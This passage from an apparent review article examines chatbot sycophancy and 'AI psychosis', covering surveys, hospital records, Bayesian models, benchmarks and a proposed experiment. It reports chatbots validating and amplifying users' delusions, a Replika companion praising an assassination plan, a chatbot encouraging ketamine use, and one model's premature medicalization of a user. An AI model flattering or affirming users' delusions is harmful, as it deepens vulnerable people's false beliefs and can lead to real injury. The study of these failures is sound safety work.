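| | Elevated risk (241) | Low risk (605) |
|---|---|---|
| Uses chatbots several times a day | 22.0% | 9.9% |
| Starts six or more conversations on a day of use | 18.0% | 9.5% |
| Usually spends over 30 minutes per session | 13.3% | 10.4% |
| Regards AI as a therapist | 46.5% | 22.0% |
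| Regards AI as a friend | 50.6% | 28.9% |
| AI can reveal that they are special, unique or powerful | 28.2% | 8.8% |
| AI has shown them how others try to control their actions | 25.3% | 6.1% |
| Others are using AI to harm them | 13.7% | 2.8% |

All these differences were significant except the one in session length. People at elevated risk used chatbots more often, but not clearly for longer each time. This doesn't quite fit the picture of marathon conversations, although a survey that groups all sessions over 30 minutes together would not distinguish the few that last all night.

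The last three rows include both kinds of experience that the rival hypotheses describe. The belief that others are using AI to harm you is a delusion-like idea about technology, like Matthews's belief about the air loom. People who say that AI has shown them how others control their actions are describing a chatbot that supported the idea, or at least seemed to. Both experiences were several times as common in the elevated-risk group.

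The survey cannot show whether chatbot use worsens symptoms, symptoms lead people to chatbots, or loneliness leads to both. Part of the association also comes from overlap between the measures, because a person who feels persecuted will tend to score high on a questionnaire about early psychosis and also agree that people are using AI against them. Buck and Maheux do not claim that the conversations did harm, and point out that a chatbot could also have helped by encouraging someone to see a doctor.

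In October 2025, OpenAI estimated in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* that 0.07 percent of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week show possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania. This is the most widely quoted figure on how many people are involved. With the 700 million weekly users that Buck and Maheux cite for July 2025, it would be about 490,000 people.

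OpenAI looked for signs of illness in messages, not for evidence that ChatGPT had contributed to the illness, so its 0.07 percent figure is not an estimate of how many people have AI-associated delusions. About one person in 300 has schizophrenia, according to the World Health Organization. If that were also true of ChatGPT's users, and a fifth of those with schizophrenia showed signs of it in a given week, they would account for nearly all of the 0.07 percent.

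False alarms could also make up much of the figure. If the detection system wrongly flagged one user in 2,000, that would be 0.05 percent of users. The figure still shows that ChatGPT is probably talking with a great many people who are psychotic or manic, so its replies to them matter even if it made none of them ill.

### Hospital records

Zachary Bergson and colleagues at Vanderbilt University Medical Center searched the hospital's records for cases after its clinicians noticed more patients arriving with delusions related to AI. They published the results in *JAMA Psychiatry* in October 2026. Their preprint, *Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting*, describes how they searched patients' records for words such as "ChatGPT" and "AI", then discarded records that were not really about AI or in which the main diagnosis did not include psychosis.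 Three raters read the notes of the remaining 73 patients.

| Group | Patients | In a first episode of psychosis |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis linked to chatbot use | 28 | 61% |
| Delusions about AI, no documented chatbot use | 28 | 29% |
| Chatbot use that seemed neutral | 17 | 18% |

The first two percentages come from *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (Psychiatric News, 2026), and the third comes from *'AI 정신병'이란 무엇인가* (Lee, 2026), a Korean blog post about the study.

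The 28 patients in the top row were among 215,712 who had received mental health care at Vanderbilt since December 2022, or about one in 7,700. Most of the 215,712 would have come for other reasons, such as depression or anxiety, so this is not the rate among people with psychosis. It is also likely to be too low because, as Lee points out, chatbot use appears in the records only if someone mentioned it and a clinician wrote it down.

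The middle row resembles the older pattern of delusions about radio and television. Among the patients, delusions about AI with no recorded chatbot use were as common as psychosis that the raters linked to a chatbot. Some patients with no recorded use may have used chatbots without telling anyone, but the row suggests that a count of delusions that mention AI would greatly overstate the number in which a conversation with a chatbot played a part.

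Among the 28 patients whose psychosis the raters linked to chatbots, the chatbot amplified existing symptoms in 64 percent and was the object of the delusion in 21 percent. Lee reports only three cases in which it brought on symptoms in someone who had none. If the raters were right, neither hypothesis is correct for everyone. Most of these patients were already ill, as the echo hypothesis holds, but the chatbot made many of them worse.

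However, the raters were judging cause from clinical notes, using a scale that nobody had clinically validated. Even if a note recorded that a patient became more convinced of a delusion while talking with ChatGPT for days, the raters could not tell from it how convinced the patient would have become otherwise.

The high share of first episodes fits the idea that agreement matters most while a belief is still unsettled. Julia Sheffield, one of the investigators, told Psychiatric News that people in the early stages are "hungry for answers" about what is happening to them. But first-episode patients also tend to be younger and may use chatbots more, and doctors usually take a fuller history when someone becomes psychotic for the first time. Raters may also be quicker to blame a chatbot when the patient has no earlier illness. The comparison with the 17 neutral users makes heavier use a less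 likely explanation, since they used chatbots too, but that group's 18 percent is only three people.

Twenty-four of the 28 cases appeared after May 2024, when OpenAI released GPT-4o, a model known for its sycophancy. If cases had been spread evenly over the whole period, about 16 would have fallen after that date. The excess could reflect a more sycophantic model, but far more people were using chatbots by then, and "AI psychosis" became a familiar phrase during 2025, which might have prompted doctors to ask about chatbot use. One cannot separate these explanations without knowing how many patients used each model.

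John Torous, the Boston psychiatrist who helped devise the four categories that Vanderbilt's raters used, told the Harvard Gazette that he expected a wave of such patients after reading the news stories, but it never came. His experience counts against a large epidemic but doesn't rule out a small effect. Even if chatbots caused all 28 of the Vanderbilt cases, that would be fewer than one new patient a month at a hospital that treated more than 200,000 people for mental health problems over the period. That increase would be very hard to notice in the total number of people with psychosis. Most of the 28 might also have come to the hospital anyway.

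## What the models predict for chatbot design

Developers decide how their chatbots respond to people with delusions, no matter how many delusions chatbots cause. The models of sycophancy and trust lead to six predictions about which design changes would help. The table gives the basis of each prediction and a result that would refute it.

| Change | Predicted effect | Basis | Refuted if |
|---|---|---|---|
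| 1. Allow only true statements | Fewer users become sure of a falsehood, but still more than with an impartial chatbot | The factual sycophant of Chandra and colleagues | Selecting true facts misleads no more users than reporting them at random |
| 2. Warn users about sycophancy | Helps most against blatant flattery, least against selected facts | Their informed user | The same warning helps as much against selected facts |
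| 3. Give examples chosen without regard to the user's guess | Corrects users better than confirming or refuting examples | *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* | Refuting examples lead as many users to the truth |
| 4. Remove the chatbot's earlier endorsements from the text it works from | Shortens spirals | The paths of influence in *The Dynamics of Delusion* | Spirals last as long after the removal |
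| 5. Disagree early | Flat contradiction works on an unsure user but costs the trust of a convinced one | Bovens and Hartmann's model of trust | Convinced users keep as much trust in the chatbot as unsure ones |
| 6. State how uncertain a judgment is and what it rests on | Agreement moves users less | The likelihood ratio of an adviser's yes | Agreement with this label moves users as much as agreement without it |

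### True statements and warnings

Costello and colleagues' experiment on conspiracy theories fits the first prediction. Telling GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments made it about two-thirds less effective at promoting a theory. But the chatbot still had instructions to persuade, and no group received an unselected set of true facts, so the experiment can't show how much of the remaining effect came from selecting which facts to present.

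In the model, reporting all the evidence would also protect users better than truthfulness alone. The factual sycophant misleads people because it draws two items of evidence and reports only one. If it had to report both, it couldn't choose which one to share, and the chance that a user ever became 99 percent sure of the falsehood would fall to 1 in 130, the same as with an impartial chatbot. A real chatbot can't report everything it finds, but it could report the balance of evidence, for example that nine of ten studies found no link.

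A warning can correct less overconfidence when a chatbot selects true facts than when it makes them up. Suppose a chatbot that always validates agrees with a user ten times in a row. A naive user multiplies the odds that their idea is true by about 58. The correct multiplier is 1 if the chatbot invents its evidence, but about 15 if it selects from true evidence. Even a perfectly informed user should therefore become more confident in the second case, and will sometimes be wrong. A fair test of warnings would also include true ideas, because a warning that made people ignore chatbots altogether would prevent some correct beliefs.

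Knowing that a chatbot is sycophantic does not always protect people. Chandra and colleagues note that Eugene Torres and Allan Brooks both came to suspect their chatbots of sycophancy but kept spiraling. They cite four studies in which some people who noticed sycophancy grew more skeptical, while others accepted it or liked it. One participant described the chatbot as "manipulating you, just not in a bad way". The model's informed user does not like sycophancy, so warnings may work less well in practice than in the simulations.

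### Independent examples

In Batista and Griffiths's number puzzle, people who saw random triples found the rule about twice as often as those who saw triples that didn't fit their guess. With roughly 100 people in each group, chance would rarely produce so large a gap, although more people dropped out of the random group.

An example that refutes a user's wrong guess can still fail to correct them because it leads them to another wrong guess. The researchers illustrate this with a task in which the rule is that all three numbers are even. The triple 2-8-14 refutes the guess "going up by two" but fits "increasing even numbers", which is also wrong. Of the 1,000 triples of even numbers up to 20, only 120 increase, so someone who takes 2-8-14 for a random draw should think it about eight times as likely under the new wrong rule as under the right one. A triple actually drawn at random from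 those 1,000 would break the new rule 88 percent of the time.

Independent examples are harder to supply outside a puzzle. A chatbot could ask someone who suspects a coworker of dropping hints to write down everything the coworker says in an hour before discussing what any of it means. That would keep the user from bringing only the suspicious remarks, though they could still read hidden meanings into ordinary ones.

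### The chatbot's own earlier replies

The fourth prediction comes from chat logs, where a chatbot's earlier endorsements were the strongest influence on its later ones. Suppose a user makes one delusional remark, the chatbot endorses it, and the user drops the subject. If the average estimates reflect real causes, deleting that endorsement from the chatbot's context (the text it works from) would lower the chance of another endorsement in its next message from 21 percent to about 9 percent.

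Two later studies tested how much the context matters. In *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) took 589 excerpts from the chats of 18 people who reported psychological harm. They gave newer models each excerpt, cut off after one of the user's messages, and scored the reply. When the models also saw 350 earlier messages, the rate at which they failed to discourage self-harm in a user with suicidal thoughts rose from 30.0 to 41.1 percent. Each additional 100 messages also raised the rate of delusion-related replies by about 4 percentage points. That increase remained after the researchers adjusted for how often the chatbot had behaved the same way earlier, so removing past endorsements would probably not undo the whole effect of a long conversation.

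Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues (2026), in *“AI Psychosis” in Context*, found that conversation history can even improve a chatbot's replies. One of the researchers played a withdrawn, depressed man called Lee in a 116-turn conversation with an early version of GPT-5, in which Lee became convinced that reality was a computer simulation. The team then gave five models none of this conversation, the first 50 turns or all of it, and sent them test messages, such as one describing a plan to stop psychiatric medication. Human raters scored each reply from 0 to 3 on several risky and several protective behaviors.

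GPT-4o's average risk score was 0.77 with no conversation history and 2.12 with the full history. The score for Google's Gemini 3 Pro rose from 0.90 to 2.08. But GPT-5.2 Instant's risk score fell from 0.33 to 0.04 after 50 turns, and its safety score rose from 1.71 to 2.71. The safety score of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 rose from 1.96 to 2.79, then fell to 2.47 with the full history. The history gave these last two models evidence that the user was in trouble, and deleting it would have made their replies worse.

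The fourth prediction may therefore hold for only some models. Researchers could test this by replaying the same conversations with only the chatbot's endorsements replaced by neutral replies. The people or programs scoring the replies should have no information about which version each came from. Liu, Zheng and colleagues took this precaution in *A Prompt-Masked Pilot for History-Dependent Safety Degradation in Multi-Turn Conversational Agents* by removing the intervention prompts before scoring.

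Simulated conversations in *Lost in Delusion* (Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues, 2026) provide some indirect support. Longer runs of replies that accepted a delusional premise were associated with fewer suggestions to seek help (a correlation of −0.44). When the user was distressed but not deluded, accepting the premise was associated with slightly more suggestions (0.26). These correlations don't show that accepting a premise changes how often a model suggests help, because a model that tends to accept premises may also tend not to suggest help.

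Editing the context works against developers' efforts to make chatbots more consistent. *The Dynamics of Delusion* calls self-consistency a "double-edged sword". A chatbot that could no longer use its earlier replies might contradict itself in ordinary conversations too. The user would also still remember the chatbot's endorsements.

### When to disagree

The fifth prediction follows from how belief and trust change together. The table below again uses the example of a chatbot that a user considers equally likely to be reliable (endorsing 90 percent of true ideas and 10 percent of false ones) or random. The chatbot contradicts the user twice, and the user updates after each reply.

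| Belief before | After one contradiction | Trust after one contradiction | After two contradictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | 60% | 4% |
| 50% | 30% | 50% | 16% |
| 80% | 63% | 34% | 49% |
| 95% | 89% | 22% | 85% |

Part of the difference arises because a firm belief takes more evidence to overturn. The rest comes from lost trust. The second contradiction divides the odds by 2.8 for the user who began at 20 percent, but by only 1.4 for the one who began at 95 percent.

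The prediction reverses for users who expect flattery, because they trust the chatbot more after it contradicts them. A warning about sycophancy might therefore help more by making users believe the chatbot when it later disagrees than by making them discount its earlier agreement.

Existing experiments only partly test this prediction. In Costello and colleagues' first study, people's trust in AI rose slightly after a chatbot argued against a conspiracy theory. This seems to count against the prediction, but those people were unsure of the theory to begin with, so they were at the stage when disagreement should work. Rathje and colleagues' participants did see chatbots as biased when the chatbots challenged their views.

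The safer models in Nicholls and colleagues' study often used gentler responses than flat contradiction. GPT-5.2 apologized for the earlier conversation, writing that "I should have redirected much more firmly". In Bayesian terms, such an apology withdraws earlier evidence for the belief instead of adding evidence against it. Suppose a user's confidence in a belief rose from 10 to 50 percent because they mistook one endorsement from the chatbot for a strict adviser's. If they accept that the endorsement was worthless, they should return to 10 percent without having to trust a new verdict. However, the apology also gives them a reason to doubt whatever the chatbot writes next, and nobody has measured which effect is larger in convinced users.

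Disagreeing early is hard to get right because the first signs of a delusion look much like stress. In *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions*, Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues (2026) sent fifteen models the same 30 messages, one a day, from a simulated man who was isolated, short of sleep and increasingly suspicious of technology. Claude Haiku 4.5 described his situation in clinical terms on day 3 and advised him to step away from the chatbot on 28 of the 30 days, which the researchers call premature medicalization. GPT-5.1 Instant settled on a clinical view by day 21 but never advised him to step away. Four other models never reached a clinical view.

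On day 3, the chatbot could suggest poor sleep as an ordinary explanation for the user's experiences, without diagnosing the user. This would do little harm if the user is well.

### Stating uncertainty and sources

A chatbot's agreement should carry little weight if the user knows that it rests only on their own account. Young and de-Wit found that people discount a human source when they learn that it is biased, which suggests that a label on a chatbot's reply could work too. But the label's wording would matter, because candor can make a source seem more trustworthy.

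A vague hedge can make a chatbot's agreement more persuasive. The wary user from the ranking of replies thinks the chatbot is equally likely to be a strict adviser or a flatterer, and a plain yes raises this user's belief from 20 percent to 30. If the chatbot adds "I could be wrong", and the user thinks strict advisers are three times as likely as flatterers to add this, the hedge alone raises the probability the user gives to the chatbot being a strict adviser from 50 percent to 75. The yes then raises the user's belief from 20 percent to 42.

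A more useful label would describe the grounds for the judgment, such as "I have checked nothing, and I would probably have agreed with the opposite view." If the user believes this, the likelihood ratio is close to 1, however honest the chatbot seems. An experiment on the sixth prediction should therefore compare vague hedges with specific statements about sources. It should also ask participants how confident the chatbot sounded to them. Sterna and colleagues could not use their four trained raters' judgments of this because the raters disagreed too much.

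### How chatbots score on tests

*The Psychogenic Machine* (Au Yeung, Dalmasso and colleagues, 2025) introduced psychosis-bench, an early benchmark of how chatbots respond to delusions. It has 16 scripted conversations of 12 messages each, moving from loneliness or curiosity to a plan to act on a delusion. A language model scored each reply for confirming the delusion (0 to 2), enabling harm (0 to 2) and suggesting help (yes or no). The eight models tested averaged 0.91 for confirmation and 0.69 for enabling harm, and suggested help in 37 percent of the messages where it was appropriate. They did worse when the user only hinted at the delusion than when the user stated it openly.

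Later tests use longer histories, real chats or better comparisons. Aquilina and colleagues paired each simulated delusional conversation with one in which the same character was equally distressed but had no delusion. The table gives the best and worst results from four tests. The scales differ, so the rows can't be compared.

| Test | Measure | Best | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Au Yeung and colleagues | Confirmation of delusions, 0 to 2 | Claude Sonnet 4: 0.26 | Gemini 2.5 Flash: 1.34 |
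| Nicholls and colleagues | Risk, 0 to 3, averaged over all histories | GPT-5.2 Instant: 0.12 | Grok 4.1 Fast: 1.91 |
| Aquilina and colleagues | Replies that confirmed a delusion at least partly | GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5: under 5% | Three small open models: 53% to 61% |
| Moore and colleagues | Delusion-related replies to real chats | GPT-5.4 mini: 11% | Grok 4.20 without reasoning: 70% |

Newer models from the same company are often better, but not always. In DelusionEval, GPT-4 Turbo gave delusion-related replies 32 percent of the time. The rate rose to about 50 percent for its successors GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, then fell to 16 percent for GPT-5.4. Claude Opus 4.7 gave relationship-related replies, such as expressions of romantic interest, 27 percent of the time, twice the rate of the smaller and older Claude Haiku 4.5. The newest model in any of these tests is GPT-5.5, and OpenAI has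 since released GPT-6.

Companies also report their own tests in system cards, the technical documents that accompany new models. Nicholls and colleagues note that Anthropic tracked encouragement of delusions in its card for Claude Opus 4.5 and reported a marked improvement on the previous generation. Google's safety documentation for Gemini 3 Pro focused on catastrophic risks instead.

A good score on one test does not guarantee a good score on another. Claude Sonnet 4 was the best of the eight models on psychosis-bench, yet it was one of the four that never reached a clinical view of the user in Sterna and colleagues' 30-day test. The tests measure different things, since a chatbot can dispute a claim without describing the user as unwell. The slower script in the 30-day test may also have given the model fewer plainly delusional statements.

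Test results also depend on how researchers reach the chatbot. Most tests use an API, a connection that lets programs send messages to a model directly, while ordinary users type into an app or website. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) compared the two in 56 conversations of 20 turns. Another language model played the user, and research assistants copied its messages into ChatGPT by hand. GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behavior through the API as on the website. GPT-5 showed somewhat more on the website. It still did much better there than GPT-4o, but it averaged almost one instance of sycophancy per turn.

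Kirgis and colleagues compared their October 2025 API results for GPT-5 with a test from August. Harmful behaviors outnumbered protective ones by about ten to one in August, but protective ones were far more common in October, even though the model's name had not changed. A published score may therefore describe a version of a chatbot that users no longer have.

In some of the failures, the model seems able to detect the danger but doesn't act on it. When Aquilina and colleagues asked models to rate users' distress, the ratings were about equally high whether or not the user was deluded. But during the most dangerous part of the conversation, the small open model OLMo-3-7B suggested help in 37 percent of replies to users who were only distressed and in 8 percent of replies to users who were also deluded.

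Telling the four open models to assess distress before replying made them less likely to enable harm, but not in delusional conversations. In those conversations, the only instruction that significantly reduced confirmation of delusions was to check for a delusion and then write a recommendation on how to respond. This approach depends on an accurate check, but OLMo missed 80 percent of delusional messages, and Llama-3.1-8B wrongly flagged 62 percent of messages from users who were only distressed. A similar signal also helped in simulations by Shimgekar and colleagues.

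These tests all measure what a chatbot writes, not what a person comes to believe. In DelusionEval, the user's next message comes from the old transcript, regardless of what the new model just replied. In Aquilina and colleagues' test, the user is another language model. The same reply can also affect two people very differently, depending on how likely they already thought the idea was and how much they trust the chatbot. When Lee asked for a letter telling his family about the simulation, GPT-5.2 instead drafted one asking them for support. The raters could score that reply as safe, but a real person in Lee's position might have sent the letter, ignored it or gone to a more agreeable chatbot.

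### The costs of less agreement

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, measured how much people mind a less agreeable chatbot. They tested four versions of GPT-5.4 mini: one told to put accuracy before agreement, one told to be gently sycophantic, one told to be strongly sycophantic, and one given no extra instructions. After repeated pressure from a simulated user, the accuracy-first version ended with the right answer to 82 percent of factual questions, compared with 60 percent for the version with no extra instructions and 9 percent for the strongly sycophantic version.

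The researchers then had 200 people discuss three policy questions, such as a four-day workweek, with one of these versions. On five-point scales, the accurate chatbot averaged 3.76 for satisfaction and 3.73 for trust, compared with 4.41 and 4.26 for the ordinary one. People also found the accurate chatbot less respectful. The version with extra sycophancy was not rated significantly higher than the ordinary one, so a company could leave out the extra sycophancy without losing approval, but removing the sycophancy already in the ordinary chatbot does seem to lower approval.

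The accurate chatbot did not change people's opinions more often than the ordinary chatbot, but it lowered their confidence in more discussions (13.9 percent against 3.6 percent). This result became less certain after correction for the number of outcomes tested. Small doubts like these might slow a spiral. People's lower trust in the accurate chatbot also fits the fifth prediction, but Naveed and Fain did not separate the effect of disagreement from that of a colder tone. If the tone caused the low ratings, developers could make the chatbot warmer without making it less accurate.

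Another drawback is that a less deferential chatbot may learn less from its users. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, argue that deference misuses a valuable ability to revise answers in light of new information. They gave four recent models factual questions, each with a claim that contradicted the model's usual answer. They varied whether the claim came from the user or from a source described as trustworthy, such as a textbook.

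Claude Opus 5 was less likely than Claude Sonnet 5 to adopt claims in general, but it was no better at telling good evidence from bad. It adopted the user's claim 21 percent of the time, compared with 78 percent for Sonnet. Although half of the claims were correct, it adopted the trustworthy source's claim only 27 percent of the time, compared with 98 percent for Sonnet. Opus's lower rate of agreement with the user is therefore not enough to show that it is less sycophantic.

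Instructions against sycophancy likewise made the models less responsive to good sources. In open models, Shapira and colleagues found a small set of weights that supported deference to users. Disabling them also weakened the models' ability to accept corrections, while leaving most other abilities intact. The models deferred to a user's false claim about as much when told that only an independent grader would see their answer, so approval-seeking is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

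Chatbots need to respond to evidence because some alarming claims are true. For example, a woman whose former partner is tracking her phone needs the chatbot to change its assessment when she describes the tracking app she found. Tests should therefore include unlikely but true claims with good evidence, and count it as a failure if the chatbot dismisses them.

### An experiment with volunteers

Moore and colleagues did not have their models talk with real people, because such an experiment is difficult to design. An ethical version could keep the structure of a spiral but remove everything personal. Volunteers could try to work out which of two machines in an invented factory is faulty. As in Chandra and colleagues' model, each inspection report would have a 60 percent chance of pointing to the faulty machine. In each of 30 rounds, the volunteer would name a suspect, read a scripted reply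 from a chatbot, and rate how strongly they believe their answer and how much they trust the chatbot.

The researchers would recruit adults with high and low scores on the Peters Delusions Inventory. A clinician would interview them first and exclude anyone with current or past psychosis or mania. The researchers would randomly assign each volunteer a chatbot that reports at random, invents supporting reports, selects from two true reports or gives both. Half the volunteers would receive a warning about sycophancy. In the last rounds, the chatbot would contradict the volunteer's view, either flatly or after admitting that it had been agreeing automatically.

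This would test the first, second and fifth predictions directly. Changing the label on each reply would test the sixth, and Batista and Griffiths's number puzzle could test the third in the same volunteers. The fourth prediction concerns how a language model responds to its own text, so testing it would first require replayed conversations.

To protect participants, sessions would last about half an hour, with a clinician on call and a rule for stopping if someone becomes distressed. The chatbot would discuss only the factory, much as Naveed and Fain's interface kept to its assigned topics. At the end, the researchers would reveal which machine was faulty and explain how the chatbot had chosen its replies. They would contact everyone a week and a month later. They would also run the study with low scorers before inviting high scorers. Volunteers would have to agree beforehand that an adviser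 in the study might be unreliable. Because this is already a mild warning, the experiment would probably understate how much warnings help.

The study would mainly compare how far each reply moves the odds in the two groups. Everyone starts undecided about the machines, so prior beliefs could not explain a difference. Detecting a difference of 0.3 standard deviations would take about 175 people in each group, and testing whether warnings help one group more would take considerably more. If high scorers gave the chatbot's agreement more weight even here, where nothing is at stake for them, that would be strong evidence that they weigh advice differently. If they did not, they might still give it more weight when the idea is frightening and about themselves.

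## What the models leave out

The simulated users in these models consider one question, rely on one source, and update their beliefs after every reply until the conversation ends. Real users differ in ways that could raise or lower their risk. Some critics also doubt that a probability can represent a delusion.

### Whether perfect reasoning is the best protection

Chandra and colleagues describe their ideal Bayesian as a "theoretical upper bound on the robustness we can expect from humans". They argue that if even a perfect reasoner can spiral into delusion, nobody should be surprised when ordinary people do, or blame them for lazy thinking.

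Perfect reasoning makes people as accurate as possible on average, but it doesn't minimize their risk of spiraling. Even with an impartial chatbot, the ideal reasoner has about a 0.7 percent chance of spiraling, or becoming nearly certain of a falsehood, within 100 rounds. Someone who ignores everything the chatbot writes can never spiral, but also learns nothing. After those 100 rounds, that person is still undecided, while the ideal reasoner favors the truth about 97 percent of the time.

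Most people fall in between. Each claim in Costello and colleagues' first study multiplied the average participant's odds by about 1.05. At that rate, an undecided user would need to hear about 95 more claims for a falsehood than against it to become 99 percent sure, while the naive user needs only 12 more replies for it than against it. A casual user would probably never hear that many claims, but Allan Brooks talked with ChatGPT for some 300 hours.

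Real users can also get bored and leave. If they had a 10 percent chance of leaving after each round, fewer than a third would stay to hear 12 replies. They can also ask a friend, who may object to the belief. An objection that divides the odds by 9 would cancel the effect of between five and six validating replies, but the chatbot can send that many more in minutes, while the friend may not call again for a week.

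Heavy use may weaken this safeguard. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) found the effect named in its title by comparing a chatbot that actively affirms users' views with a neutral one that presents several perspectives. People who find their friends tiring compared with a chatbot may consult them less.

The upper-limit claim therefore holds only when everything else is equal. If two people have the same conversation, the same starting beliefs and the same correct understanding of the chatbot, the better reasoner will, on average, end up closer to the truth. We can't infer from this whether the public is more or less at risk than the simulated users.

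### Delusions with many parts

Most of the models reduce a delusion to the probability that one statement is true, but real delusions usually involve many connected ideas. *Using Co-Occurrence to Evaluate Belief Coherence in a Large Non Clinical Sample* (Pechey and Halligan, 2012) examined delusion-like, paranormal and religious, and social beliefs in the general population. Beliefs from the same group occurred together more often than chance would predict, though some associations were weak.

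These connections let a chatbot strengthen a belief without mentioning it. Suppose a woman is 20 percent sure that her neighbors are watching her. She thinks there is a 60 percent chance that her landlord gave them a key if they are watching her, and a 10 percent chance if they are not. If a chatbot convinces her that the landlord gave them a key, she should become 60 percent sure that they are watching her.

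Extra details should also make a story less likely to be true as a whole. If a story has five details and each is 80 percent likely given the ones before it, the chance that all five are true is only 33 percent. A person who finds a delusion more convincing with every added detail may be making a mistake that a model of one statement cannot represent. Modelers could fix this by using networks of connected statements. A validating chatbot would probably still mislead people in such a model.

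### Whether delusions are beliefs

It is harder to explain why many people do not act on their delusions. The psychiatrist Eugen Bleuler observed that none of his patients who thought they were generals had ever tried to behave like one. *Hallucinating with AI* (Osler, 2025) cites this alongside Karl Jaspers's view that deluded patients live in both a psychotic world and the ordinary one, but usually act according to the latter. Bleuler's patients may have passed the 99 percent threshold that Chandra and colleagues set for dangerous action without acting on their delusions.

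A Bayesian can answer that actions depend on their likely consequences as well as on beliefs. A patient might be certain that he is a general and still see no benefit in giving orders on a hospital ward. This answer works less well for someone who is sure that her food is poisoned and eats it anyway.

Osler suggests that a chatbot may sometimes help turn a delusion into action. In December 2021, Jaswant Singh Chail went to Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow to kill Queen Elizabeth II. He believed he was a Sith assassin from *Star Wars*, and psychiatric assessors judged him psychotic. Sarai, his companion on the chatbot app Replika, had told him that it was impressed and that his plan was "very wise". Osler thinks this may have made a private delusion feel like a shared reality, but calls the idea speculative. One case cannot show that Sarai's replies caused him to act.

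In *Rethinking AI Psychosis*, Nielsen and Osler (2026) consider it superficial to treat delusions simply as false beliefs. Psychiatrists traditionally recognize delusions by their certainty, resistance to argument and impossible content, but a delusion can lack any one of these. Nielsen and Osler work in phenomenology, a branch of philosophy that studies the structure of experience, and in their view psychosis changes a person's whole sense of what is real and what they share with other people. A strange belief is then a sign of that change, and measuring confidence in the belief would miss most of what has happened.

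The models require only that a person's confidence responds to what they hear, so delusions can differ from ordinary beliefs in other ways. Brooks's confidence apparently did respond, and he acted on his belief. The models are therefore probably most useful for cases like his, and least useful for a patient who is certain of being a general but never gives an order.

### Causes other than evidence

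*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* uses a model to show that a chatbot can mislead people who have no wish to believe it, but people in real cases may have had that wish. Chandra and colleagues note that their model covers only how beliefs form, so it leaves out the excessive chatbot use and social withdrawal often seen in these cases.

Hudon and Stip place chatbots within the stress-vulnerability model, which Joseph Zubin and Bonnie Spring proposed in 1977. In this model, psychosis develops when stress exceeds what a vulnerable person can cope with. A chatbot that is available all night may keep the user awake, and may replace people who would have questioned the user's ideas. Hudon and Stip propose measuring whether hours of use, night-time use and emotional intensity have a greater effect on people with a history of trauma, poor sleep or unusual beliefs.

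Some of these causes could work through quantities already in the models. Sleep loss might make coincidences seem more significant, and loneliness might make a user trust the chatbot more. Others do not work through evidence. Eugene Torres took more ketamine on his chatbot's advice, and the drug would have affected his brain whether or not the advice persuaded him of anything else. A model in which replies change only beliefs leaves out this route to psychosis, even though it began with a chatbot's reply.

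It is difficult to tell whether a chatbot's reply changes a user's belief by offering evidence or by appealing to the wish to be special, because one reply can do both. In the chat logs that Moore and colleagues studied, a chatbot told one user to expect to be "eventually trusted" and "probably heavily recruited". That promise is poor evidence that the user's idea is right, but it gives the user a reason to want it to be. The equation from Ghosh and colleagues includes a liking for flattery, but it multiplies this by the chatbot's tendency to agree, so researchers could infer only the product of the two from changes in a user's confidence.

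If the harm came mainly from lost sleep, a neutral chatbot that kept people up all night would do about as much damage as a sycophantic one. Researchers could investigate this by comparing heavy night-time users of more and less sycophantic models, since it would be unethical to keep vulnerable people awake for an experiment.

### Delusion as a social problem

Another view is that delusions come more from problems with social abilities than from problems with reasoning. *Derationalizing Delusions* (Bell, Raihani and Wilkinson, 2020) points out that 40 to 50 percent of patients with delusions show no sign of jumping to conclusions on the beads task. Most people with severe cognitive difficulties after a brain injury never develop delusions, and people with delusions usually reason normally about other subjects.

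Healthy people can also acquire very strange beliefs from one another. Communities have panicked about a phantom anesthetist gassing residents and about windshields supposedly damaged by H-bomb tests. Such mass delusions usually fade within weeks, as the community loses interest. In one family, a husband, two sons, a sister-in-law and a nephew all came to believe that neighbors were using technology to persecute them through the ceiling.

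People with a delusion usually hold it alone and keep it even when they lose friends over it. Most delusions also concern other people, such as persecutors, secret lovers, or those who will recognize the person's importance. Bell and colleagues therefore propose that delusions involve a problem with coalitional cognition, the abilities people use to form alliances, judge status and belong to groups. They also cite evidence that dopamine is involved in both delusions and social behavior.

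Bell and colleagues concede some exceptions to their theory. Delusions of parasite infestation often involve no other people, and delusions that an outside force controls one's movements may require a fault in how the brain monitors actions. Standard tests of social cognition also barely predict delusions. Bell and colleagues reply that these tests mostly measure how someone judges individuals, not how they deal with groups and alliances. That may be right, but then much of the direct evidence for their theory has yet to be collected.

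If a user's social abilities are normal, a chatbot might influence them as a small, isolated religious group influences its members, through intense contact with the group and little with anyone else. A belief sustained this way should fade when the contact ends. If a user's coalitional cognition is impaired, the belief may change little in response to what other people or the chatbot say. On this theory, the chatbot's agreement could matter more for healthy users than for those who are most ill.

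The social theory is an alternative to explanations that blame faulty reasoning, but not to Chandra and colleagues' model, in which the user reasons perfectly. Unlike every Bayesian model, though, it allows for someone who values a chatbot as an ally to adopt its view even while knowing that it agrees with everyone. Agreement from such a source should not change a Bayesian's beliefs.

### Whether Bayesian models can fail

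Bowers and Davis (2012) object that Bayesian theorists can adjust priors, likelihoods and the values people place on outcomes until the model fits the data. Almost any behavior can then look optimal, which makes the theory impossible to refute. They add that Bayesian theories rarely predict behavior better than simpler ones.

If a user is 60 percent sure of an idea after a chatbot endorses it, each row of the table explains that level of confidence equally well.

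| Belief before the endorsement | Effect on the odds | Belief afterward |
|---|---|---|
| 14% | × 9 | 60% |
| 20% | × 6 | 60% |
| 40% | × 2.25 | 60% |
| 60% | × 1 | 60% |

In the first row, the user treats the chatbot as a strict adviser, and in the last row, the chatbot's endorsement has no effect. Nobody measured Brooks's confidence before ChatGPT first praised his idea, so a modeler could choose whichever row fit the theory.

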